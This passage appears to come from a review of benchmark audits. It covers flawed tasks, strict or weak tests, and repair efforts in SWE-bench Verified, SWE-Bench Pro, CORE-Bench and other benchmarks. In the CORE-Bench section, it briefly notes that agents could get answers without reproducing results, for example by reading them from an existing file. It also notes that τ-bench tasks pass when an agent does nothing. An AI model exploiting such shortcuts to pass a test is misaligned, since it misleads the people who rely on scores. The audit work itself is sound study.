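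| Pattern | Tasks | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defective pull request | 30 | The original fix was incomplete or introduced a bug, and developers had to correct it later |
| Scope creep | 22 | The pull request did more than the issue asked |
| Incomplete specification | 18 | Later discussion added to the issue or changed it |
| Follow-up pull request | 3 | An earlier change had already done part of the work |
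| Unspecified literal | 1 | The tests demand exact wording or an exact value that the issue doesn't give |

Someone who reads only the statement and the tests cannot see most of these patterns. In sympy-13852, for example, the original fix caused random test failures that another change had to repair, but the benchmark still uses it as the reference solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is why the 2024 screening removed so few defective pull requests. Defective pull requests affect 6% of SWE-bench Verified and 8% of SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 similar tasks in other programming languages. Scope creep, which a reviewer can see by comparing the issue with the tests, affects 4.4% of Verified and 11% of Multilingual.

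Three of the five patterns concern requirements missing from the task statement. The other two, defective and follow-up pull requests, don't make a task underspecified. A defective pull request may give the task a wrong answer key or weak tests, and a follow-up leaves the solver with less to do. The first three patterns account for 41 labels, so at most 41 tasks have one of them. At least 35 of the 68 tasks do, because the defective and follow-up patterns can cover no more than 33. By this audit, between 7.0% and 8.2% of the benchmark is underspecified.

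Wang and colleagues tried to avoid relying on personal opinion when identifying the third pattern, incomplete specification. They counted an issue as incomplete only if a maintainer had asked the reporter for missing information, such as code that reproduces the bug or a description of the expected behaviour, or if the maintainers had later agreed to change the issue's content. In sympy-20916, the reporter supplied important code after a maintainer asked for it, but the task statement contains only the original text.

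This rule is easier to apply consistently than OpenAI's 2024 question about whether an issue was clear enough, but it misses gaps that nobody asked about. A maintainer who knows the project may understand a vague report immediately, and a developer who will write both the fix and its tests has no reason to ask the reporter what to call the new function.

The count of one for unspecified literals looks too low. The only example is astropy-13033, where the issue calls for an error that tells the user which columns are missing, but the test requires exact wording. Another SWE-bench Verified task, django-16667, seems to fit the same definition because its date widget must return exactly "0-0-0". A missing function name, as in pylint-4551, doesn't fit any of the five patterns well. In a comparison on another dataset, Wang and colleagues accept a task with a mismatched function name because the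 name does not change the meaning of the request, although a solution can still fail the hidden tests because of it.

Misalignment and failure went together. None of the 131 agents on the benchmark's leaderboard had solved 34 of the tasks, and 14 of these (41.2%) were misaligned, compared with 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. Without the 68 misaligned tasks, 84 of the agents change rank, mostly by one or two places, and their scores rise by an average of 2.77 points. If an agent scores b on the aligned tasks and m on the misaligned ones, removing the latter raises its score by

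(68 / 500) × (b − m).

An average rise of 2.77 points therefore means that agents scored about 20 points lower on misaligned tasks. Many agents evidently still passed these tasks, which is expected if nearly half have defects that don't necessarily cause a correct solution to fail. Wang and colleagues caution that the correlation does not prove that misalignment caused the failures.

### Why the rates differ

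Aggarwal and Hu produced a still higher figure in November 2026. They had two language models read the issue and tests for each of the 500 tasks, and flagged a task when both models judged that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. They flagged 117 tasks, or 23.4%. On tasks whose status was already known from other evidence, the pair had caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Adjusting for both kinds of error barely changes the result:

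(0.234 − 0.04) / (0.89 − 0.04) ≈ 0.23.

The adjustment assumes that the models do equally well on borderline tasks, and Aggarwal and Hu tested them only on clear cases.

| Audit | Tasks examined | What counts as a fault | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 that five submissions failed | An unclear issue or overly strict tests | 5–10%, by extrapolation |
| OpenAI | The 138 that o3 did not solve consistently | A flaw that makes the task extremely difficult or impossible | At least 16.4% |
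| Wang and colleagues | All 500 | A pull request that doesn't match its issue | 13.6% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | All 500 | Tests that reject at least one reasonable fix | 23.4% |

Wang and colleagues' 13.6% and OpenAI's 16.4% cover largely different defects, so the similar figures do little to confirm each other. Nearly half of Wang and colleagues' 68 misaligned tasks have a defective pull request, which OpenAI's engineers were not specifically looking for. OpenAI's largest group, the 49 tasks with overly strict tests, corresponds most closely to a pattern that Wang and colleagues found once. The groups that match best are OpenAI's 26 tasks that test unmentioned functionality and Wang and colleagues' 22 with scope creep.

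Definitions explain less of the gap between Brand and Denain's estimate and OpenAI's, since both looked for unclear statements and unfair tests in tasks that models failed. Brand and Denain found faults in 35% of the 40 tasks they read, and OpenAI found faults in 59.4% of its group. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 95% interval for the smaller sample runs from about 22% to 50%. OpenAI's group should, if anything, have contained a smaller share of flawed tasks, because it included some that models occasionally solved. A more likely reason is that six engineers reviewing each task notice more faults than reviewers making a single pass through 40 tasks. The extrapolation then widened the gap by leaving out every task that most of the five submissions had solved.

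Aggarwal and Hu's figure is higher than OpenAI's partly because they used a stricter standard, which requires the tests to accept every reasonable fix. They also examined the tasks that o3 solved reliably, which OpenAI skipped. They flagged 5% of the tasks that nearly all of the 30 best leaderboard submissions had solved, and 85% of those that none of the 30 had solved.

Aggarwal and Hu then checked whether the flags corresponded to lost points. The 30 submissions had solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. From the failures on flagged tasks, they collected 2,186 solutions that had failed only the tests for the reported problem and broken nothing else in the project. A language model loosened the test requirements that the issue did not support, and each revised set of tests still had to reject the original code and accept the reference solution. Of the 2,186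 solutions, 61% passed the revised tests.

Loosening any test lets more solutions through, so Aggarwal and Hu also had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tests, 29% of the failed solutions then passed, most of them on five tasks, and the ones that Aggarwal and Hu inspected had often missed a related case of the bug. Some of the 61% are probably wrong too. If all of the 61% were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 7 to 12 points, which is the most that the flagged tests can have lowered their scores.

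OpenAI's audit and Aggarwal and Hu's experiment are therefore better evidence than the 13.6% of how many points an honest solver can lose to unfair tests. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed" but still cites the estimate of 5% to 10%. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro in its place.

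## Audits of many benchmarks by checklist and by language model, July 2025 to June 2026

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified assigned at least six engineers to each of 138 tasks. Few benchmark builders can afford that, and researchers use hundreds of benchmarks. From mid-2025, several groups tried cheaper methods that could cover many benchmarks at once. They began with a checklist and in 2026 turned to language models that read a task's files or the records of attempts at it.

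### Ten benchmarks checked by hand

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for people who build agentic benchmarks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. They compiled it from their own experience, good practice in existing benchmarks and defects that others had reported. Its three parts cover the soundness of the tasks, the soundness of the grading, and how openly the builders report weaknesses. They applied it by hand to ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench. Seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and all ten fell short on reporting.

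These figures count benchmarks, not tasks. A flaw that spoils 2% of a benchmark's tasks counts as much as one that spoils half of them, so "seven out of ten" can't be compared with the 16.4% that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

Only a few checklist items concern what a task statement leaves out. One is whether the prompt names the versions of the tools the solver should use. Another concerns graders that extract the answer from a longer response and assume a particular format. For example, the grader for MATH, a set of competition problems, looks for the answer after the word "Answer:". The checklist advises builders to state any such assumption in the prompt. A builder can find such an assumption without knowing any mathematics, because it is visible in the grader's code.

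Five of the six new defects that Zhu and colleagues list inflated scores by producing false positives. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service conversations, 38% of the airline tasks are impossible by design. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. The sixth defect was in OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer. Changes to websites since its release had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section, which lowered one agent's score there by 28 points.

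None of the six defects was a task statement that omitted a requirement, perhaps because of how people use a checklist. A weak grader can affect a whole benchmark, and running one agent that does nothing is enough to expose it. A missing requirement usually affects a single task, so somebody has to read that task to find it.

Benchmark builders have since used the checklist to review their own benchmarks. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies it to Agent4Sci, a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published machine learning results in science. Under task validity, it describes the software environment, the isolation of agents from the test data, and pilot runs that exposed shortcuts. It doesn't discuss whether the task statements include everything the grading requires, so a builder can evidently complete the checklist without checking this.

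### Comparing a task's own files

BenchGuard, which Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, makes this comparison for every task. It gives a language model the task statement, the reference solution, the grader's code and a description of the environment in a single call. It prompts the model to work out what the statement requires, trace the reference solution line by line, trace the grader, and then look for gaps in the statement.

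For each gap, the model must determine whether a solver could discover the missing detail while working. BenchGuard ignores a missing column name, for example, because a solver can find it by opening the data file. It counts an omission as a defect when the solver has no way to find the detail, such as which statistical method or cut-off the author had in mind.

One question in BIXBench, a benchmark of data analysis in biology, asks for all genes whose activity differs significantly between groups. The reference program first removes two samples, labelled KL3 and WL3, which the question never mentions. A solver who follows the question as written will keep them and get a different answer. Experts had reviewed this question and left it unchanged, but all five language models that Tu and colleagues tested flagged it. A biologist might think the removal sensible, but the models were comparing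 the question with the program, and only the program includes the removal.

BIXBench also provides an independent test of BenchGuard's accuracy. Experts had re-reviewed 50 of its questions and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided these revisions into 24 issues and classified 21 of them as underspecified questions. The experts' edits support that classification, since for 17 of the issues they changed the question but not the answer.

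The best single model found 13 of the 24 issues, and the five models together found 20, but at least three models agreed on only 11. Accepting any single objection catches far more defects than a majority vote but also produces more false alarms, as with the three reviewers of each SWE-bench task. The five models reported 383 findings for the 50 questions, many of them duplicates. Tu and colleagues sorted through the 272 that matched none of the experts' revisions. Only 24 described a clear contradiction that could change the answer, and these concerned five questions. The others included complaints about the grader with no demonstrated effect on scores, objections to defensible scientific choices, and requests for information that the solver already had. The sorting took less than an hour, and the models cost less than $15.

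A language model decided whether each finding described the same problem as an expert's revision, so the numbers depend partly on its judgment. When two other models were used as the judge, the total fell from 20 to 19 with one and 17 with the other.

BenchGuard prompts the model to assign a defect to the task statement when the defect could belong to either the statement or the reference solution. For example, the removal of the two samples could be an unstated requirement or a mistake in the reference program, and under this rule it counts as an unstated requirement. The rule partly explains the high share of underspecified statements among BenchGuard's findings.

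Tu and colleagues also ran BenchGuard on the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, another benchmark of scientific data analysis. Its creators and nine subject experts had already checked the tasks in several rounds. BenchGuard found 12 defects that the creators later confirmed, 7 of them in the task statements. One statement specified a heart-rhythm file called ecg_1000hz.csv, while the reference solution used a different file. The method can therefore find real problems that specialists missed, but this result doesn't measure how many it overlooks, because BenchGuard itself produced the list of defects.

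### A model auditor for 168 benchmarks

Wang and colleagues (not the team behind PAIChecker) released Auto Benchmark Audit in May 2026. It replaces BenchGuard's single call with agents that can open files, search them and run commands. The first agent downloads a benchmark and records where each task's statement, tests and reference answer are stored. A second agent then takes one task at a time, reads those files and reports any defects, each with a severity label, the file that supports the finding and a suggested repair.

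In *static mode*, the auditor reads only the task's files. In *trajectory mode*, it also reads the record of a model's attempt at the task and the test output.

Wang and colleagues had the agent judge tasks by their question about five imagined developers. A task is defective if most of the five, shown only the prompt, would write solutions that the tests reject. Because no real developers take part, the result depends on how well the model, Claude Opus 4.7, can predict what they would do.

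This test doesn't quite match its severity scale. If only two of the five would choose an interpretation that the tests reject, the task should be labeled 1 (a minor issue) on the scale, but by this test it has no defect. The number of minor issues is therefore less reliable than the number of major ones (a label of 2).

Wang and colleagues chose benchmarks cited in at least two of five recent model releases, and added benchmarks from the 2025 NeurIPS conference on machine learning. They ran the auditor in static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, usually sampling 200 or 500 tasks from each of the larger ones. The auditor reported a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%.

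| Field | Tasks audited | With a major issue | With only minor issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% | 15.7% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% | 13.3% |
| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% | 24.4% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% | 16.8% |
| Images and text | 8,330 | 24.7% | 13.3% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% | 20.3% |
| Retrieval and search | 2,210 | 17.1% | 21.1% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% | 14.2% |
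| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% | 8.1% |

The rate of major issues varied widely between benchmarks, so the overall 25.7% is not the rate for a typical benchmark. A different selection could easily give a different overall rate. In science, the auditor reported major issues in 5 of the 198 graduate-level questions in GPQA Diamond and in 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. In safety, it reported them in 6 of 200 tasks in one benchmark and in 115 of 116 in another.

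Defects in the task statement made up a larger share of the issues in science (69%) and mathematics (65%) than in other fields. Most of these tasks have a short answer, a simple grader and no software environment, so there are few places for a defect other than the statement and the answer key.

Even when a large share of the issues concern the task statement, few tasks may be affected. If the 65% applies to the 490 major issues in mathematics, about 320 of them concern the statement, so at most about a tenth of the mathematics tasks have a major statement defect. The same calculation for science gives at most about a quarter. In safety and in retrieval, more than half of the issues concerned the grading. Tasks in these fields often have complex answers, and another language model often grades them.

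The result for mathematics is the reverse of what Zhai and colleagues found in Humanity's Last Exam, where wrong answers far outnumbered faulty questions. The exam's difficulty filter had collected questions with wrong answers, which may explain much of the difference. The methods also differ. An auditor can notice a missing condition by reading the question closely, but usually has to solve the problem to find a wrong answer. A model that mainly reads could therefore miss some wrong answers and overstate the share of defects that are in the questions.

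### How accurate the model auditors are

An auditor can report false defects and miss real ones, so its accuracy needs two measures. *Precision* is the share of reported defects that are real, and *recall* is the share of real defects that the auditor reports.

The best evidence on recall comes from Terminal-Bench 2, whose maintainers had proposed repairs to 22 tasks without knowing about the audit. In four tasks, they changed only computing resources or the reference solution. From the other 18, Wang and colleagues extracted 21 separate issues that could affect a solver. In trajectory mode, the auditor had found 14 of these (67%) and partly identified another 3. One of the 14, a test that downloads files from the internet while it runs, was not addressed by the maintainers' repairs. Excluding it, the auditor found 13 of 20.

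The auditor was much better at finding defects in task statements than other defects. Wang and colleagues classified 10 of the 21 issues as problems with the task statement, and the auditor found 9 of them. It found 5 of the 11 that concerned the tests or the environment.

One of the nine was in a task that involves installing Windows 3.11 in QEMU, a program that simulates a computer. The solver must set up QEMU so that other programs can send it keystrokes. QEMU offers several ways to do this, but the test works only if the solver has created a control channel at /tmp/qemu-monitor.sock, a location the statement never mentions. The statement defect that the auditor missed was in a task about speeding up a database query. The statement didn't forbid changing the database, but the grader rejected any solution that did.

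To measure precision, Wang and colleagues had people review a sample of 56 major findings from static mode. The reviewers fully confirmed 73% of the findings and fully or partly confirmed 91%. They rejected a finding about a task from Toolathlon, a benchmark of office-style work with many tools. The task requires the solver to list sources for 20 models and prefer official websites. The auditor had objected that, for one model, the grader accepted only a link to a private individual's copy of the code.

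If the same precision applied to all the tasks with a major issue, the 25.7% would shrink to between

0.257 × 0.73 ≈ 19% and 0.257 × 0.91 ≈ 23%.

This adjustment is rough. The reviewers judged individual findings, and a task with several major findings is still defective if even one is correct. The auditor reported an average of 1.6 major issues per affected task, so removing incorrect findings should reduce the number of affected tasks by a smaller percentage than the number of findings. But the 56 findings came from 12 well-known benchmarks, none of them in the medical or safety categories, where the auditor reported the most defects. If its precision is lower there, the true figure could be below 19%. With only 56 findings, the 73% precision also has a 95% interval of about 60% to 83%.

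If the auditor finds only two thirds of the real defects, as it did in Terminal-Bench 2, correcting for the missed ones would raise the estimate from 19% to about 28% (19% / 0.67). The false alarms and missed defects would then roughly cancel out. But the two-thirds figure comes from trajectory mode on one benchmark, whereas the 25.7% comes from static mode on all of them.

Static mode probably misses more. It reported major issues in only 21 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI's engineers had judged at least 82 extremely difficult or impossible. Static mode therefore gave a major label to at most about a quarter of those tasks. Including minor issues, it flagged only 57 tasks. The auditor did flag both tasks that OpenAI had described in detail, pylint-4551 and sympy-18199, without having read OpenAI's account.

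Giving the model more freedom to investigate seems to have helped only a little. Wang and colleagues ran Auto Benchmark Audit on BenchGuard's two lists of known defects, with the same language model in both systems. Auto Benchmark Audit found 15 of the 24 issues in BIXBench, compared with 13 for BenchGuard, and each system found 10 of the 12 in ScienceAgentBench. Auto Benchmark Audit costs about 60 cents per task, and BenchGuard with a single expensive model costs about 12 cents. Both cost far less than the 2024 review of SWE-bench, which took more than an hour of human time per task.

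### Errors that stronger agents exposed

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a published research paper. In its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, the agent receives the paper's code and data, gets the code to run, and answers questions about the output. After a few grading errors were corrected by hand, an agent set up by the researcher Nicholas Carlini had a nearly perfect score on the 45 tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) then rechecked the tasks.

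Nadgir and colleagues started from the agents' logs, which record every step of an attempt. They used Docent, a tool that uses language models to search logs for specified patterns. The model searched the logs of answers marked wrong for signs that the agent had completed the task correctly, and checked the logs of answers marked right to see whether the agent had really reproduced the result. People then read the logs of all the failed tasks and any others the model had flagged.

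They found errors in 15 of the 45 tasks:

- 7 had grading errors.
- 4 were unsolvable, for example because a dataset was no longer online.
- 3 had unclear or underspecified questions.
- 1 had a wrong answer in the key.

In 4 of the 15 tasks with these errors, and in another 16 without them, an agent could get the answer without reproducing the paper's results, for instance by reading it from a file that was already there.

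One of the three unclear questions asks for the best accuracy on a test dataset but doesn't say which dataset. There are probably more than three ambiguous questions, because some of those listed under grading errors have more than one correct answer. In one, an accuracy figure appears unrounded in a text file and rounded in a chart. An agent reported the unrounded value, but the grader accepted only the rounded one.

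Nadgir and colleagues dealt with some ambiguities by changing the grader instead of the question. One question asks for the color of the line with the highest value of a measure, but the paper's code draws two charts of that measure in different colors. The revised benchmark, CORE-Bench v1.1, accepts either color, so it no longer marks a valid answer wrong.

According to Nadgir and colleagues, these errors were hard to find with weaker agents. Earlier agents often could not install compatible versions of the software a paper needed, so they never produced an answer, and nobody could see that the grader would have rejected a correct one. In one task, the builders had run the code three times with the same answer each time. Later, several agents failed the task without any visible mistake, so the team ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied from run to run. In another task,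 the answer depends on whether the solver uses Python 3.6, as the original paper did, or Python 3.12 with newer libraries. The checklist's item about naming tool versions is meant to catch this problem.

The argument is convincing for errors that appear only when the code runs, but weaker for the unclear questions. Someone who compared the question about "a test dataset" with the paper's output could have seen the ambiguity before any agent attempted the question.

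Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, corrected 15 and added 10, which left 39. The best agent scored 100% on the revised set, and the next four each scored 97.4%. The researchers expect to find further problems, because some defects show up only in particular attempts and the auditing model searches only for patterns that someone has specified.

### Reading files and reading attempts

Wang and colleagues ran both modes of Auto Benchmark Audit on eight benchmarks. Of the major issues that trajectory mode found with the help of an attempt at the task, static mode, which reads only the files, also reported an average of 53% as major. The figure ranged from 29% to 63% across the benchmarks, excluding one with very few tasks. Static mode missed the other issues or gave them a lower severity.

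The 53% measures agreement in one direction only, so it doesn't show how many findings from static mode were missing in trajectory mode. Wang and colleagues report that some defects, such as ambiguous descriptions of the data, are mainly visible in static mode. Some of the disagreement may also be due to chance, since two runs of a language model in the same mode can produce different findings.

Overall, trajectory mode flagged more tasks. In SWE-bench Verified it flagged at least 75, compared with 57 in static mode. This minimum follows from the published scores. One submission had solved 374 of the 500 tasks, or 74.8%, and its score rose to 88.0% when Wang and colleagues removed every flagged task. Even if it had failed all of the removed tasks, a rise of that size requires the removal of at least 75:

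374 / (500 − 75) = 88.0%.

An auditor that knows an attempt failed may be too ready to blame the task. Wang and colleagues checked for this bias by comparing flags on tasks that agents had passed and failed. If trajectory mode added flags only because agents had failed, those flags should fall on failed tasks. But on most of the benchmarks, it gave major labels to about as many passed tasks as static mode did, or more. This makes it less likely that the auditor simply blames the task whenever an agent fails, though it could still be too lenient towards an agent when reading a particular failed attempt.

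The value of an attempt also depends on how much of it the auditor sees. Tu and colleagues gave BenchGuard the complete programs that an agent had written for ScienceAgentBench, and four of the five models then found more of the known defects. For BIXBench they supplied only short summaries of the agent's work. Two models found more issues, two found fewer, and one found the same number. The summaries helped expose one ambiguity that all five models had failed to identify exactly from the files. The task required a "KEGG enrichment" analysis, which looks for known biological pathways in a set of genes, and two standard methods fit that description. The ambiguity was easier to see once the summary showed how an agent had done the analysis.

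If an agent hasn't seen the tests or the reference solution, its attempt at a task is an inexpensive blind re-implementation. The log shows where a reasonable solver departed from the grader's requirements. But it reveals an unstated requirement only if the agent reaches the point where that requirement matters and then chooses differently from the task's author.

Auditors who also read successful attempts can catch some of the unstated requirements that an agent meets by luck or from memory. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.2's solution to django-14725. Comparing that task's statement with its tests would reveal the same gap without any attempt.

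## SWE-Bench Pro from written requirements to repair, 2025 to October 2026

In 2024 OpenAI discarded more than two thirds of its SWE-bench sample, including most of the long tasks. Scale AI, a company that produces data for training and testing AI models, chose to add missing information to underspecified tasks instead of discarding them. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) introduced 1,865 tasks from 41 software projects. According to Scale Labs, the company's research arm, experts refined underspecified issues to preserve their technical challenge.

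OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro in February 2026, when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. In October, Scale AI published a repaired version. The audits concern the 731 public tasks, which come from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. The other 1,134 tasks are private.

### Requirements written from the tests

Each task comes from two consecutive *commits* (saved versions of a project's code). The solver receives the earlier version, and the later one supplies the reference solution and the hidden tests. Deng and colleagues left out small changes, so the reference solutions average 107 lines across about four files.

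Commit messages often contain too little detail to serve as task statements. One commit is titled "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)" and has no description. (vCard is a file format for address-book entries.) Scale AI's writers expanded it into a full report with steps to reproduce the problem and the expected behaviour.

The solver receives up to three texts:

- The *problem statement* describes the bug or the wanted feature in the style of a GitHub issue.
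- The *requirements* list what the solution must do. The writers based them on the tests and the reference solution. If a test looks for an exact log message, for example, a requirement gives that message.
- The *interface* lists new or changed functions and classes, with their names, locations and inputs. The writers included it only where a solution has to create or alter something that other code calls.

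Human reviewers also dropped tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad, but they did not rewrite the rest. The design relies on the added text to make the task statement match tests that developers had written for one particular fix.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect of the added requirements and interface by removing them. With both included, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7%. With the problem statement alone, the models solved 8.4% and 8.2%. About two thirds of the successes therefore depended on these additions, even though Deng and colleagues also write that agents should be able to solve a task from the problem statement alone.

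They attribute the drop to false negatives, since a model without the additions will often choose names or behaviour that the tests reject. But the additions could also raise scores because they contain part of the solution. The experiment removed the necessary details and the helpful ones together, so it can't separate the two effects.

### When a requirement gives the answer away

Adding a requirement to make a task fair can also give away part of the solution. In scikit-learn-14520, the solver had to decide what to do about an option that had no effect. Quoting the expected warning in the requirements would have made the test passable, but it would also have removed that decision from the task.

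In the club's task, "sort by age, oldest first, and by surname within each age" specifies the missing behaviour and leaves the solver to write the script. An author could get the same list with "sort by surname, then sort again by age in reverse, with a method that keeps ties in order", but that wording also gives the solver the algorithm.

Yao and colleagues' condition for a well-formed task, B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G), does not prevent this. Every added requirement enlarges B(P), the behaviour the statement requires, and so helps it cover B(T), the behaviour the tests check. The condition still holds if the author adds requirements until the statement covers everything the reference solution does, B(G).

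Deng and colleagues write that requirements "never include specific code implementation and don't leak solutions". Their published example seems to contradict this. Open Library, a website that aims to have a page for every published book, needed to fetch missing book details from Google Books. One requirement describes behaviour: the program must log a warning and skip the record if Google Books returns several results for one book number. Others name particular places in the code. The solver must add "google_books" to a list named STAGED_SOURCES in one file, save the fetched details with Batch.add_items in another, and use the function stage_bookworm_metadata in a third. A developer with only the feature request would have had to find those places, which is a large part of the work in an unfamiliar project.

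Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a rival benchmark, uses the same task as its example of an over-specified one. Snorkel AI counts 6,008 characters and about 39 names from the code in the SWE-Bench Pro text, compared with 639 characters and no such names in its own version. Its text can be this short because an agent writes tests to suit each submitted solution, so the names don't have to be given in advance. However, the fairness of the grade then depends on a model's judgement of each solution.

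*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* proposes a minimum that a benchmark builder should disclose about names. A fixed test can reject a correct solution over a name only if the test and the reference solution both use that name. The paper's method therefore lists new names that the reference solution defines and the tests use, or that the tests define and the reference solution uses. For each name, it gives what a programmer could read from the line that declares it, such as its kind, file and inputs, but doesn't describe how it works.

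The researchers compared this minimal list with a broad one modelled on SWE-Bench Pro's approach. They ran three models once each on 131 of the benchmark's Python tasks.

| Information added | Names per task | GPT 5.6 Luna | MiniMax M2.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 77 solved | 8 solved | 11 solved |
| Names shared by solution and tests | 1.2 | 91 solved | 20 solved | 17 solved |
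| The broad list | 17.2 | 95 solved | 29 solved | 29 solved |

GPT 5.6 Luna, the strongest of the three, got 14 of its 18 extra successes from the minimal list. The weaker models gained another 9 and 12 tasks from the broad list. Names that no test uses can't cause a false negative, so those gains probably came from help in solving the tasks, though some could be due to chance.

The minimal list is incomplete, because tests also check values, messages and special cases that have no name. These have to be described, and descriptions tend to reveal the solution. For a task in Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, the minimal entry gives the name, file and inputs of a new function that finds a suitable language setting. The full hint, 13 times as long, also names the command to run, the settings to prefer and the error to raise. A test might reasonably check the error, but the command is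 one way of implementing the function.

The experiments with descriptions gave inconsistent results. On 68 tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 20 with the minimal entries and 49 with added descriptions. In a separate comparison, with nearly the same information in a different layout, it solved only 19, and GPT 5.6 Luna fell from 50 to 39. The descriptions were also a language model's imitations of SWE-Bench Pro's human-written requirements. The results therefore don't show how many points the original requirements added to models' scores.

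### OpenAI's audit of July 2026

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined the benchmark much as it had SWE-bench Verified, and reported the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter first checked each task's instructions, tests and records of models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews then covered those 286.

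In the first review, several agents investigated each task independently. They could run the tests and read the rest of the project's code, which helped them tell a real gap from one that nearby code would fill. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgement. This review marked 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) as broken.

In the second, five experienced software engineers examined each task, judging it from the statement, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the filter's analysis or any model's attempt. They then assigned defect types and severity labels, and sent disagreements for further review. This review marked 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30% of tasks broken.

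It sorts the defects into four types: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests that let incomplete solutions pass, and misleading prompts that point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The engineers' judgements overlapped with the defect types that the agent review had assigned in 74% of cases. The engineers gave a task several labels more often than the agent review did. Part of the disagreement is probably over whether an unstated requirement counts as a defect in the tests or in the prompt.

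Most of the gap between the agent review's 200 tasks and the engineers' 249 may come from weak tests. Low coverage was the label engineers chose most often on each of about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), while the agent review gave that label to about 30 (4.1%). If each task counts under one main defect, the other three types account for about 180 tasks in the engineers' review and 170 in the agents'. The two reviews would then have found similar numbers of tasks that are unfair to solvers, between 23% and 25% of the benchmark, though not necessarily the same tasks.

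Both totals could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. They could also be too high if reviewers looked harder for faults because they knew the filter had flagged every task they reviewed. OpenAI says that "not broken" was never the most common human label for a flagged task. It doesn't explain why the engineers' total still leaves out 37 flagged tasks.

Aggarwal and Hu found a similar rate without such a filter. Their two model judges read the full specification of all 731 tasks, including the requirements and interface, and flagged 258 (35%) for overly strict tests alone. The same judges had flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified. They gave their most serious score, which means that the tests check how the developer wrote the fix, to 45% of the flagged tasks in SWE-Bench Pro and 33% of those in Verified. By this measure, the written requirements did not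 make SWE-Bench Pro fairer than Verified. The comparison slightly favors Verified, which had already lost many long tasks, whose tests can depend on more details.

The judges probably also missed some of the faulty tasks. In a test on SWE-Bench Pro tasks already known to have overly strict tests, they caught 35 of 45, or 78%. Correcting for this, and assuming the 4% rate of false flags measured on Verified, gives

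(0.353 − 0.04) / (0.78 − 0.04) ≈ 0.42.

Aggarwal and Hu had no SWE-Bench Pro tasks known to be sound, so the 4% is a guess, and 42% could easily be too high.

The best model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks that the agent review found broken, because its score of 80.3% is about 587 tasks and only 531 weren't broken. Even if it passed all 30 broken tasks with low-coverage tests, it also passed at least 26 whose tests were too strict or whose prompts were incomplete or misleading.

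OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced developers to test models. Such benchmarks would avoid the mismatches found in mined tasks, but their writers could still leave out information they know, as the faulty questions in Humanity's Last Exam show.

### Scale AI's repair

Dan, Da and colleagues published a revised public set in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* in October 2026. Da was also a first author of the original benchmark, so its makers were partly reviewing their own work. Twenty-three contracted engineers helped with the review.

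The SWE-Bench Pro tasks were repaired in three rounds. The first corrected 40 software environments, and in the second an automatic audit flagged 387 tasks. Engineers revised these and ran the audit again on each batch until about 700 of the 731 tasks passed. Revising tasks until they pass one audit corrects only the faults that audit can detect, and in the third round two new audits still flagged 200 tasks.

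The new audits used different evidence. In the artifact audit, a language model compared each task's statement with its tests and reference solution. The model flagged 161 tasks, and a person reviewed the flags. In the failure audit, a language model read failed attempts by four combinations of model and software, and flagged a task when the tests had rejected a reasonable solution. It flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the artifact audit had not flagged.

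Scale AI's 200 flagged tasks are a different set from OpenAI's 200, which its researcher judged broken at the end of a review. Engineers had yet to check Scale AI's tasks when they were flagged, and then spent 404 hours on them, or about two hours per task. After the final review, 68 of the tasks had been repaired, 43 were unchanged, and Dan and colleagues had discarded the other 89.

The final review covered the whole set and led to changes in 340 more tasks. The released benchmark has 642 tasks, 391 of which were repaired individually.

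| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated requirement | 119 | 22 |
| Statement contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Statement gives the solution away | 18 | 4 |
| Tests too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

Repairs and discards together affect 480 tasks, or 66% of the benchmark. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because about half of the 480 had problems only in the grading software or environment. Many of those repairs stopped the grader from running tests unrelated to the task.

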